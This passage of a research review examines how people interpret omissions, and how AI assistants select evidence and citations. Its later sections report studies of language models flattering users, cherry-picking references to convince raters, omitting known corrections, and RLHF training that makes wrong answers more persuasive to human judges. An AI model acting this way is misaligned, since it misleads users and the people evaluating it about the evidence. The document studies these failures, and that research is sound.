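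Barnett and colleagues describe the speaker in between these extremes with an equation much like the one for a teacher. In place of the learner's belief in the truth, it uses her belief in the claim that the speaker wants her to accept. With w* for that claim and u for the stick he shows,

P_speaker(u) ∝ P_listener(w* | u)^β

The listener in this formula doesn't consider why the speaker chose each stick. β has the same role as the teacher's α, so when β is 0 the speaker picks at random from his five sticks. Barnett and colleagues call this selection rule *rhetorical sampling*.

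Of the 804 people recruited online, 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. Participants first said which of five sample sticks each contestant would show. They then acted as judge and rated how strongly the stick they saw supported the contestant's side, from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

Two-thirds of participants had expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant who wanted a long average, their mean rating was 34.7, so the evidence backfired. Among the other third, the mean was 50.1, so the weak stick had no effect. The first group adjusted their ratings in the right direction, but much less than they should have if the contestant always showed his best stick. Their ratings make more sense if they thought he only tended to show it. The model fitted the data best with a β of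 2.26.

Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people to expect strong or weak evidence, so some other difference between the groups might explain the result. For example, less attentive participants might have chosen a weaker stick in the first part and stayed near 50 in the second. The attention checks and participants' written explanations make this less likely. Asking everyone to think like a contestant first may also have made them more suspicious. Similarly, in the experiments by Shafto and colleagues, students who had played the teacher drew more of the predicted conclusions as learners.

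Another explanation for the effect doesn't involve suspicion. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), an earlier study asked people how likely a Republican election win was. Those who had read one weak piece of evidence for a win rated its likelihood at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for those who hadn't, although an independent group agreed that the evidence favoured a win. The researchers suggest that mentioning one weak cause makes people forget other possible causes of the same result. The abstract of the original 2011 paper by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, reproduced in *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, claims that one of its experiments ruled out the idea that people infer a lack of stronger evidence.

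Both explanations may be right in different situations. Barnett and colleagues accept that forgotten causes can produce the effect, but forgotten causes wouldn't explain why the effect appeared only in people who expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Their formal comparison of models is less decisive. The model that took account of participants' expectations did best, but its lead over the best model without social reasoning was small compared with the uncertainty in each score.

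A speaker who expects suspicion may avoid his strongest argument to appear neutral if the listener isn't sure what he wants. Barnett and colleagues think some participants who expected weaker sticks may have been reasoning this way. A milder selection of facts might then persuade the listener more than a glowing one.

### Misleading people with true examples

*A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) extends models of cooperative communication to a receiver who also considers how helpful the sender is. A sender who wants to hide the truth can lie, but the receiver may find out. The paper therefore concentrates on senders who instead say little of relevance, or who mislead the receiver without saying anything false. *Where the truth lies* (Navarro, Ransom and colleagues, 2019) traces this kind of deception to "sampling implications", meaning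 what an example suggests about how the sender chose it.

In the rectangle game, someone who wants to hide a large rectangle can mark two points inside it that are opposite corners of a 3 × 3 rectangle. Both labels are true, but a learner who trusts him as a teacher will confidently draw the 3 × 3 rectangle. If she knows that he wants to mislead her and would never mark the true corners, she can rule out that rectangle. But 24 others still contain both points, so she can't tell which is the true one.

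*Inferring truth from lies* (Oey and Vul, 2022) is more hopeful about what a suspicious listener can learn. It proposes that people can recover the truth even from false messages if the speaker has more to lose from bigger lies and the listener knows which way the speaker wants to mislead them. For example, a buyer who expects every salesman to exaggerate a little can discount each claim a little. But a flatterer leans toward whatever view the user has expressed, so the user has to correct for the effect of her own opening remark. Enke's participants had to correct for their own first guess in the same way, and many failed even though they knew the selection rule.

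### Why people correct in one study and not in another

Knowing about the filter or the motive isn't enough to make people correct for one-sided selection. The studies differ in whether anything else in the task led participants to think about the missing facts.

| Study | What participants knew | What might have drawn attention to the missing facts | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | The filter | Questions about kinds of rock that nobody had sampled | In the right direction |
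| Enke, standard version | The filter | Nothing | Half on average, but often all or nothing |
| Enke, simpler numbers | The filter | Less arithmetic to distract them | Complete for the median participant |
| Enke, with the hint | The filter | A direct reminder | Nearly complete for the median participant |
| Jin and colleagues | That senders could withhold information | Repeated feedback, where they had it | Too little in many cases without feedback |
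| Barnett and colleagues | The speaker's motive | Planning the contestants' moves beforehand | Partial among two-thirds, none among the rest |

Participants who had to rate large rocks could hardly avoid noticing that the robot hadn't collected any, whereas Enke's participants had to give an average and could easily compute one from the numbers they saw. Silence may be especially easy to overlook because the receiver in a disclosure game has nothing to look at when the sender stays silent, while the judge in the Stick Contest at least sees a disappointing stick and can wonder about it.

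Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured correction. Hayes and colleagues tested whether two groups given the same rocks but different stories gave different answers. Someone who made half the right adjustment would add to that difference and count as evidence that people correct. Enke compared each answer with the correct one, so the same person would count as halfway between full correction and none. The two results are compatible if people adjust in the right direction but often not far enough.

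The conflict over feedback is harder to resolve. Perhaps silence in a disclosure game is easy to recognise, so a receiver who keeps finding bad news behind it can learn to distrust it without understanding why. Across six problems with different numbers, Enke's participants learned only that their estimates had been wrong, and had to work out why for themselves. A migraine patient may get even less feedback, because she may never find out about the facts her assistant left out.

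These experiments also suggest a problem with telling people to think about what is missing. In Enke's task, the reminder worked because participants knew that the hidden numbers contradicted their guess. A patient who believes that a helpful expert chose her three facts has no similar knowledge of what was left out. If a reminder makes her wonder why nobody mentioned side effects, and she still trusts the source, she may conclude that there are none, which is a larger error than the selection neglect the reminder was meant to correct.

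## Experiments on whether people read AI systems as cooperative speakers

What a chatbot leaves out will reassure a patient only if she thinks it chose its words to help her. Researchers have tested a related assumption, that speakers choose their words to be understood, by telling people that a message came from an AI. People infer meaning beyond the literal content of an AI's words, though in some experiments they infer less than they would from a person's. No published experiment seems to have measured what people conclude from an AI's omissions.

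Suppose you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did at a talent show, and she answers, "Alex sang a song." You would probably gather that the performance was dull. That implied judgment is a *conversational implicature*, a meaning that the listener works out from what the speaker said and what she could have said instead. The example comes from the test materials in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026). The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners make such inferences by assuming that speakers follow a *cooperative principle*, which means trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say enough.

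### Why "red" means the red square

Psychologists study implicature with a *reference game*. A speaker and a listener both see a red square, a red circle and a green triangle. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". He says "red".

Taken literally, "red" fits the square and the circle equally well. If the speaker had meant the circle, he could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. There is no message "square", so if he meant the square, "red" was his best option. The listener should therefore lean towards the square.

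The usual model of this reasoning is the *rational speech act* model. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, give its rule for the speaker, where m is what he means and u is what he says:

P_speaker(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log P_listener(m | u) − C(u)])

The listener in this formula takes words literally, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. If every message takes the same effort, the rule reduces to P_listener(m | u)^α, the teacher's rule from Shafto and colleagues' model.

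With α = 1, a speaker who means the red circle says "red" one time in three, because "red" would leave a literal listener 50 per cent sure of the circle and "circle" would make her certain. A speaker who means the square always says "red". A listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "red" therefore gives the square a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and further rounds of reasoning raise it to 0.83 and 0.875. A learner in the treatment example reaches the same figures if the only possible reports are "benefit" and "harm", because she takes the missing "harm" as a sign of safety, just as the listener takes the missing "circle" as a sign of the square.

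The listener in the game wants to know which object the speaker has in mind, and the speaker can't be wrong about that. When someone is learning about the world from a teacher, she also has to trust that the teacher knows the subject. A person could therefore interpret a chatbot's "red" correctly and still doubt what it tells her about medicines.

Effort also matters more in conversation than in Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, which has no penalty for longer lessons. A speaker may leave something out because the listener already knows it and saying it would waste time. Unlike a patient asking about a medicine, the listener in the game can see every possible message.

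### Messages from ChatGPT

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) asked 40 native English speakers to play the listener and told them that ChatGPT had sent the messages. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and saw how the researchers had supposedly described the objects to it in text. They also played three practice rounds as the speaker to learn which messages were available.

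In each of 24 rounds, participants divided 100 points among three objects according to how likely ChatGPT was to mean each one. Eight rounds had an ambiguous message like "red" above. A listener who took "red" literally would give 50 points to the square and 50 to the circle. At the end, participants explained one of their choices. Mayn and colleagues compared the results with an earlier study, in which Mayn and Demberg had told participants that the speaker was an adult or a four-year-old child.

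| Supposed speaker | Average points for the implied object | Explained the choice by the message not sent | Described a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

Messages from ChatGPT moved people about half as far from 50 as messages from an adult did. But when the same participants saw a similar puzzle from the speaker's side, 25 of the 40 said in their own words that ChatGPT would use a process of elimination to find the unambiguous message. Mayn and colleagues then explained this reasoning and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most of the participants who answered 5 had just interpreted ChatGPT's messages almost literally.

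Some of these people may have missed the inference until the questionnaire pointed it out. Even some participants who thought an adult had sent the messages stayed near 50. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people believed ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but didn't assume it would. This difference matters for a learner, because if a source can teach her but isn't trying to, she has no reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves out.

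Mayn and colleagues cite an experiment by Peña and others that fits the second explanation. People describing objects to a partner considered a computer's point of view less than a person's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer was a collaborator with a shared goal. Participants in the ChatGPT study knew only that ChatGPT had generated the messages.

Mayn and colleagues didn't assign people to the three speakers at random, which weakens the comparison with the adult speaker. The ChatGPT group might have been worse at the game for some unrelated reason. On unambiguous messages, the groups' estimates in the statistical model were within about half a point of each other, so the ChatGPT group was probably paying as much attention. But almost everyone gets those rounds right, so they reveal little about who can manage the harder ones.

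The evidence for a gap between ChatGPT and the child is weaker than the evidence for a gap between ChatGPT and the adult. Mayn and colleagues report both gaps as statistically significant, but their model didn't account for some people finding ambiguous messages harder than others did. If the standard deviations they give describe differences between participants, ChatGPT is about 2.4 standard errors below the adult but only one above the child, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

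The result may also be out of date. Participants rated their experience with ChatGPT at about 2 out of 5, and the cover story concerned the text-only GPT-3.5 version. Wu and Cai review older experiments in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than as an advanced one, although both behaved identically. People's beliefs about a machine therefore affect how they talk to it, and those beliefs have changed. In more recent typed conversations, people picked up the vocabulary and style of language models at roughly the same rate as they do with other people. Regular chatbot users might give ChatGPT's messages more than 60 points today, or fewer if they have learned that it often words things carelessly.

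### A joke or a mistake

Irony also depends on what the listener thinks the speaker intended. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025), one person says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and gets the reply, "You ate so healthily!" The reply is obviously a joke if a friend says it, but if a machine says it, the machine may have misunderstood.

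Rao and colleagues showed exchanges to 59 Mandarin speakers, telling 30 of them that a person had written the replies and 29 that an AI companion had. Each participant saw 40 exchanges with an odd reply, mixed with others in which the reply made literal sense. Afterwards, they said whether each odd reply was ironic, a misunderstanding, polite or something else.

Those who thought a person was speaking called about 70 per cent of the odd replies ironic and 15 per cent misunderstandings. For the AI companion, the figures were about 55 and 39 per cent, so people often credited the AI with a deliberate joke but suspected an error much more often than they did with a person. Brain recordings fit this pattern. A late response that researchers associate with rejecting the literal meaning was about half as strong for the AI's irony as for a person's.

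Wu and Cai describe an experiment in which a speaker looks in a refrigerator and says, "there are bananas and apples", without mentioning the pears. When participants explained the omission, they blamed inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often if the speaker wasn't a native speaker of the language. If people explain an AI's omissions in the same way, they will be less reassured by them. A patient who supposes that her assistant left out liver damage because it had never come across the finding would be much less reassured by its silence, as in the treatment example when the source might not know about the harm.

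This protection would weaken as people came to think that AI systems know more. Wu and Cai's model includes a value between 0 and 1 for how knowledgeable a speaker seems to the listener. They set it at 0.85 for a native adult and 0.25 for an artificial speaker, citing the publicity about language models' factual errors, and they expect the second value to rise as models improve. These values are assumptions chosen to illustrate the theory, but they lead to a testable prediction. If people come to believe that a language model knows more than an ordinary adult, nonsense from the model should surprise them more than nonsense from a person. By the same logic, they should find its silences more reassuring than a person's.

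### Believing a source one distrusts

The preprint *How humans process language (they think) is machine generated* reports that people believed the content of sentences labelled as AI-generated even when they judged the source unreliable. They also accepted the sentences' *presuppositions*, which are claims that a sentence assumes without stating. For example, "The tablet's effect on the liver wears off within a month" presupposes that the tablet affects the liver. A reader who had never heard of this effect could object, but usually she adds it to what she knows.

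In a second experiment, people treated an unreliable human source in much the same way. The preprint concludes that readers take a generally cooperative stance towards AI text and may reason about it as they do about human language.

This task and the one in the ChatGPT study depend on different parts of cooperation, so their results don't necessarily conflict. To accept a sentence and its presuppositions, a reader only has to assume that the writer is describing things as they are. To pick the red square, she also has to think about a message that the speaker didn't send. The migraine patient could believe all three facts about her tablet, and their presuppositions, without drawing any conclusion about side effects. The preprint is therefore better evidence that people believe what an AI tells them than that they expect it to tell them enough.

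### Alerts that leave something out

People can also fill in words that an AI deliberately omits. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this with a game in which 114 people each monitored four delivery drones. The screen showed 24 numbers, including each drone's battery level and altitude, and the player had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, the player received a briefing on either most or only a few of the problems to come.

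A voice assistant told 56 players about each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low"), in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, it used a model of what the player already knew. If the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce a problem the player didn't expect.

After a shortened alert, players clicked on a problem the alert could refer to in 95.3 per cent of cases, compared with 97.9 per cent for full alerts from the same assistant. Their first click after a shortened alert was right 92.7 per cent of the time, while someone going by the words alone would have been right 29 per cent of the time. Players took about 0.6 seconds longer to respond after a shortened alert ended, but shortened alerts were more than a second quicker to say, so players responded about half a second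 sooner overall.

Das and colleagues point out that they presented the task as teamwork. The fictional Mission Control gave the player and the assistant the same briefing, whereas participants in the ChatGPT study shared no task with ChatGPT. Das and colleagues suggest that in a collaborative setting, people may fill in what an AI's messages leave out even if they don't think it unusually competent or trustworthy. Players' ratings of competence and trustworthiness were not reliably higher for the assistant that shortened its alerts than for the one that didn't.

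The two experiments also asked people to do different things. A player who hears "battery low" can find the right drone by remembering the briefing or glancing at four battery levels, without wondering why the assistant didn't name it. Das and colleagues found that, among the numbers an alert could refer to, players had 58 per cent higher odds of clicking first on one they had already expected to become critical, even after allowing for the value on the screen. This shows that players used what they knew to interpret the alert, but not that they reasoned that the assistant would have named the drone if they hadn't been briefed about it.

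The small difference between 95.3 and 97.9 per cent also does not isolate the effect of leaving words out. The assistant shortened an alert when it predicted that the player would understand, so the shortened alerts probably concerned easier problems. And "battery low" could refer to more than one failing battery, any of which counted as correct.

Overall, players with the adaptive assistant caught 85.8 per cent of problems, and players with the other assistant caught 78.5 per cent. Most of this gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. The adaptive assistant announced 94.1 per cent of the problems missing from the briefing, while the other announced 38.3 per cent, so what it announced may have mattered more than how it worded the announcements.

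The assistant that gave full alerts ran out of speaking time before the late problems arose. It could then only beep without naming a problem, and players caught only 47.3 per cent of the problems that arose late in a scene. The lack of an alert may have reassured them, or they may have been looking at the wrong numbers, since they had 24 changing ones to watch. To test this, researchers could remove the beeps, then tell half the players that the assistant announces every problem it detects and the other half that it often runs out of time. If a missing alert reassures people, the first half should check the screen less than the second half while the assistant is quiet.

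### Children, robots and voice assistants

Few results bear on whether children treat a talking machine as a teacher more readily than adults do. These results are mixed, and most of them concern whether children think a machine is knowledgeable.

The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* describes an experiment by Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues with three- and five-year-olds. A competent robot and an incompetent human gave different nonsense names to things the children didn't recognise, such as the top of a turkey baster. Five-year-olds were much more likely to use the name the robot gave, while three-year-olds showed no preference.

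By the age of five, a child may prefer an accurate machine to an inaccurate person. But she can trust the name a robot gives an object without thinking that the robot wants her to learn anything. In terms of the trust model by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, she may think the robot is knowledgeable without thinking it is helpful.

Evidence about what children think a robot intends is less encouraging for robot teachers. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi et al. (2026) showed videos of a person and a robot looking at objects to 58 Italian children aged three to five. The children took the person's gaze as a sign of what the person liked, but didn't do the same for the robot. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots*, neither gaze seemed to change the children's own preferences.

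If children can infer little about what a robot wants from its gaze, the teaching cues that natural pedagogy emphasises may also work less well when a robot gives them. The experiment can't settle this, because looking at something one likes is different from showing it to a pupil. A robot that called the child by name and said "I'm going to show you how this works" might have more success.

*Conversational Agents and Children* (2023) cites a study whose title states that children prefer to learn from smart devices but don't trust them more than humans. *Learning Affects Trust* (2022) cites research in which children trusted robots less after learning that people program them. But in workshops about conversational agents, which include voice assistants, students' views of the agents' trustworthiness didn't change significantly.

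The most useful experiment with children would repeat the squeaky-toy study with a robot as the teacher, but nobody seems to have done this. If children treat the robot as a helpful teacher, they should explore the toy less after a complete lesson than after the same lesson cut short. If they explore equally after both, they probably don't expect the robot to have shown them everything.

### The missing test of omissions

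There also seems to be no experiment in which adults are told that an AI chose a set of examples and researchers measure how far they generalise from them. Engineers have studied the related problem of how a robot should choose demonstrations for people. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery robot on a building site. Workers could cooperate with it better if it showed them when it would drive through mud and when it would take a long detour. But a worker who watches three demonstrations must also decide whether she has seen everything that matters, which depends on what she thinks the robot was trying to do.

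In an experiment by Shafto and colleagues, people saw cards with lines of different lengths and accepted a narrower range of lengths if they thought a teacher had chosen the cards than if they thought the cards were a random sample. The experiment would be easy to adapt by adding a third group, who would see the same cards but read that an AI chatbot had chosen them in reply to a request for help. If their range matched the teacher group's, they would be treating the chatbot as a teacher. If it matched the random-sample group's, they would be ignoring how the cards were chosen or assuming that the choice had no purpose.

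If people in a version with medicines read the three favourable facts about the migraine tablet and still worry about side effects, researchers would also need to find out why. People may think the chatbot doesn't know about side effects, or that it left them out to please the reader. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the chatbot had read every trial of the tablet. These participants should find the lack of any mention of side effects reassuring if ignorance was the explanation, but stay worried if they suspected flattery.

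## Tests of the evidence and citations that language models select

Many AI assistants now search the web and cite sources that researchers can check. Suppose scientists have run ten trials of the migraine tablet, three favourable and seven unfavourable, and the patient asks an assistant about the research. The answer can go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | What the assistant does | What a checker needs |
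|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Cites a trial that nobody ran | A search for the title |
| Unsupportive source | Cites a real trial of a different tablet | The trial report |
| Unrepresentative source | Cites two favourable trials and no others | The other eight trials |
| One-sided summary | Cites all ten, but describes the three favourable ones at length and the other seven in half a sentence | All ten trials, and a view of what a fair summary would include |

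A patient can expose an invented source in a minute. But if the assistant cites two favourable trials and leaves out the rest, the patient can read both papers and find nothing wrong. Unrepresentative sources and one-sided summaries are failures of selection, and everything in the answer may be true. They are also the hardest faults to measure, because the checker has to know about evidence that the answer omits or plays down.

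### Convincing a rater with quotations

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a search engine. The model searched Bing, copied passages from the pages it opened, and wrote an answer that cited them. People compared pairs of answers, and could judge accuracy from the passages without researching the question themselves. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons and used most of them to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to ones written by humans using the same browser 56 per cent of the time.

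A rater in this scheme sees the passages the model copied, but not the ones it left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing".

This doesn't require any planning by the model. Suppose one answer in twenty happens to rest on one-sided passages, and the reward model scores such answers highest. There is then a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 64 answers is one-sided, in which case the user gets a one-sided answer.

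Nakano and colleagues thought they saw early signs of cherry-picking because WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They tested this with three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, such as "When did the moon landing happen?", "Could the moon landing really be fake?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Questions that assumed the false belief seemed to get inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the belief. The researchers scored the claims in the answers, not the passages cited, so the test provides little evidence about cherry-picking itself.

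WebGPT's choices could also be lopsided when the user gave no opinion for it to agree with. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 of its answers to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The version they used had learned from human demonstrations and didn't use the reward model, so training on raters' comparisons can't explain the result. The cause might be the text that GPT-3 learned from, the search results or the demonstrators' own assumptions.

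*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backed each answer with a single quotation. The software forced the model to copy the quotation word for word from a page that Google had found, so it couldn't invent one. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80 per cent of factual questions and 67 per cent of questions that needed an explanation.

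A quotation can support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, which requires a supporting quotation. Few pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer.

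They also point out that a study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. GopherCite could offer only one quotation per answer, so it couldn't show that the evidence was mixed. Both teams suggested training models to look for evidence against an answer as well as for it, which would show the rater some of what the answer had left out.

### Which answers do people reward?

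WebGPT and GopherCite give reasons to expect that training models for human approval encourages selective answers. Records of people's choices show whether people favour such answers, or at least answers that agree with their own views.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's choices between answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the others held constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

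Because the analysis held truthfulness constant, it can partly rule out that people prefer agreement only because users are usually right, though this depends on how well GPT-4 could recognise a truthful answer. In the same collection, however, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin of 14.5 percentage points in favour of agreeable answers when users made correct factual claims, but only 3.4 points when they made mistaken moral or interpersonal ones. Much of the preference therefore seems deserved.

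In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points on questions where little was at stake to 16.3 on questions where a lot was. In HH-RLHF, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader scores answers from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit agreement. An answer that leaves out a relevant concern gets a 4. But the margins combine all seven kinds of answer, so they don't show how often people preferred an answer because of what it left out.

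Other tests show what happens when developers optimise for the answers people choose. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also used the preference model from the training of Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of several answers. Heavier optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The researchers then altered the preference model's input so that the user explicitly asked for the truth. This change to the scoring alone made the selected answers more truthful.

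*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. In 150 hours of sessions, people judged a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known correct ones. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading questions and 18 per cent on the programming problems. Better answers can't explain the increase, because the rate covers only wrong answers. However, these figures don't separate the effect of selective evidence from that of confident wording or code that was harder to check.

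### Do citations win votes?

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on AI systems that search the web. Members of the public asked their own questions, read answers from two unnamed systems and could vote for the better one. In seven weeks, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models. Answers with more citations tended to win.

To test whether the content of citations affected the votes, the researchers took about 800 conversations and used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between otherwise equal answers, one extra unit of supporting citations on the model's normalised scale would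 raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 57.2 per cent, and one extra unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7 per cent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Training on these votes might therefore reward irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations of every kind, so voters may have liked something other than the citations. Some citations were counted as irrelevant when the answer claimed only slightly more than the cited page supported.

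Users were also slightly more likely to vote for answers that cited technology sites, community platforms or social media, and slightly less likely to vote for answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that its articles were often too broad, or too out of date for questions about recent events. User approval could therefore affect which sources a model picks even when the user has expressed no opinion.

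Readers with more expertise don't seem to reward the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who could open the cited papers. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra citations relative to its rival, after allowing for length and differences in content. It rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation of extra diversity. A smaller set of 169 choices by people who had or were studying for PhDs showed the same pattern.

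These two results may not conflict. Search Arena's voters asked about subjects ranging from sport to software, while Hou and colleagues' voters judged work in science, and the two analyses controlled for different things. Neither analysis shows whether expertise, access to the papers or the subject explains why the results differ.

It would also be a mistake to read a taste for diversity as a taste for balance. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources:

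Diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites the three favourable tablet trials once each scores 1.58, and so does an answer that cites one favourable and two unfavourable trials once each. Even an expert who prefers diverse citations may choose the answer that leaves out the unfavourable trials.

Replacing human raters with language models may change which citations earn a reward. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four models, which couldn't open the papers. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had, by between 5.2 and 7.5 points per standard deviation. Skywork penalised having more citations by 12.8 points, while two other models showed no significant preference for more or fewer.

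Some researchers have trained models on people's preferences about citations. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes 6,000 sentences labeled to show which kinds of statement people most want a citation for. Training on such labels could help a model put citations where readers need them, but it wouldn't teach the model to choose a representative trial for the sentence about the tablet.

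### Audits of AI search and research agents

*DeepTRACE* (2025) audited finished products, both AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search for longer and write a report. The reports used less overconfident language than the answers from some ordinary search modes, but most of the reports on contested issues were one-sided. The share was 54.7 per cent for GPT-5's deep research mode, 63.1 per cent for YouChat's and 94.8 per cent for Microsoft Copilot's.

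In deep research mode, 74.6 per cent of YouChat's statements and 97.5 per cent of Perplexity's had no support in the systems' own sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across the systems. Some products also listed links that their answers never cited, which could make an answer look better researched than it was.

Most unsupported statements and inaccurate citations are examples of what the table calls an unsupportive source. One-sidedness is closer to a failure of selection, but it describes the answer rather than the evidence behind it. If nine of ten good studies point the same way, an answer that leans heavily in that direction may be fair. To show that an agent selected unfairly, an auditor would also have to read what it found and didn't use. Companies update these products often, so the 2025 figures are better evidence that one-sided answers were common than that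 any particular product still gives them.

Newer tests often check whether citations are accurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark called DeepResearch Bench that scores a report's overall quality separately from the number and accuracy of its citations. A report can score well on quality even if readers can't verify some of its citations. Another benchmark, BrowseComp, uses questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. It tests whether an agent can persist with a search, but a one-line answer leaves little room for balance.

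A working link can also lead to a poor source. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), earlier audits found citations that users couldn't click on, and systems that answered from memory without a live search. The paper adds a check on whether AI wrote the cited pages, using detection software such as Pangram. A machine-written page about the tablet would pass a test of whether the source exists, and if it repeated the answer's claim, it would also pass a test of whether the source supports the answer.

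*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence and leave contradictions visible. If an agent kept such a record for the migraine tablet, an auditor could compare the trials it had read with the ones it reported. The patient could also see that the results of seven trials contradicted the answer, without searching for them herself.

### Search results and the wording of the question

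Even if an audit proved that an answer was unrepresentative, approval training might not be the cause, because the search engine determines which sources the model sees. If it returns only favourable trials, an impartial writer who reads all of them will still produce a one-sided answer. GopherCite sent the user's question directly to Google and answered from the results. WebGPT wrote its own searches, and *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* notes that today's leading services often let the model decide what to search for. When the model makes that decision, it and the search engine can add to each other's errors. For example, if the patient sounds hopeful, the model might search for "benefits" of the tablet and get a page of favourable results.

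Researchers can separate the effects of writing and search by giving different models the same documents, which they can't do by comparing finished products. In the main collection that Hou and colleagues analysed, both answers in each pair draw on the same retrieved papers, so any difference between their citations must come from the models that wrote them. Hou and colleagues studied which answers readers preferred, but someone who read all the retrieved papers could use the same pairs to study which model had selected from them more fairly.

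A chatbot that answers from memory has no set of documents to choose from. Batista and Griffiths cite work that traced sycophancy to the later layers of a model's network, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned. This suggests that some sycophancy arises while the model composes its answer, not from selecting among stored facts. Such an answer might look just as selective to the patient, but a better search engine wouldn't fix the sycophancy.

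The user may also have asked for one side. If the patient writes "Give me three reasons to try this tablet", three favourable facts are a correct response. Many questions are less clear, such as "Why do people like this tablet?", which might be a request for its advantages or for a full account. An audit that uses loaded questions can't easily tell a model that follows the request from one that flatters its user.

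A better test keeps the request the same and changes only what the user reveals about herself. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* did this by asking assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. In some versions, the user said that she really liked the text or had written it, and in others that she disliked it or hadn't written it. The assistants' comments were more positive when she said she liked the text and more negative when she said she disliked it. The text had the same merits and faults each time, so the assistants must have changed either which ones they mentioned or how strongly they described them. GPT-4 graded only how positive the comments were, so the results don't show which of these changed.

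The same paper tested whether assistants would leave out a correction they could have made. The researchers chose 15 famous poems and checked that each assistant could name the poets. They then asked for an analysis of each poem but credited it to someone else. The assistants often discussed the poem as that person's work without mentioning the real poet. Ignorance can't explain the omission, but the assistants might have been following instructions, since the user had asked for an analysis and not a correction. The assistants in both tests date from 2023, so the results can't show how often current ones do the same.

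### When the user's opinion is evidence

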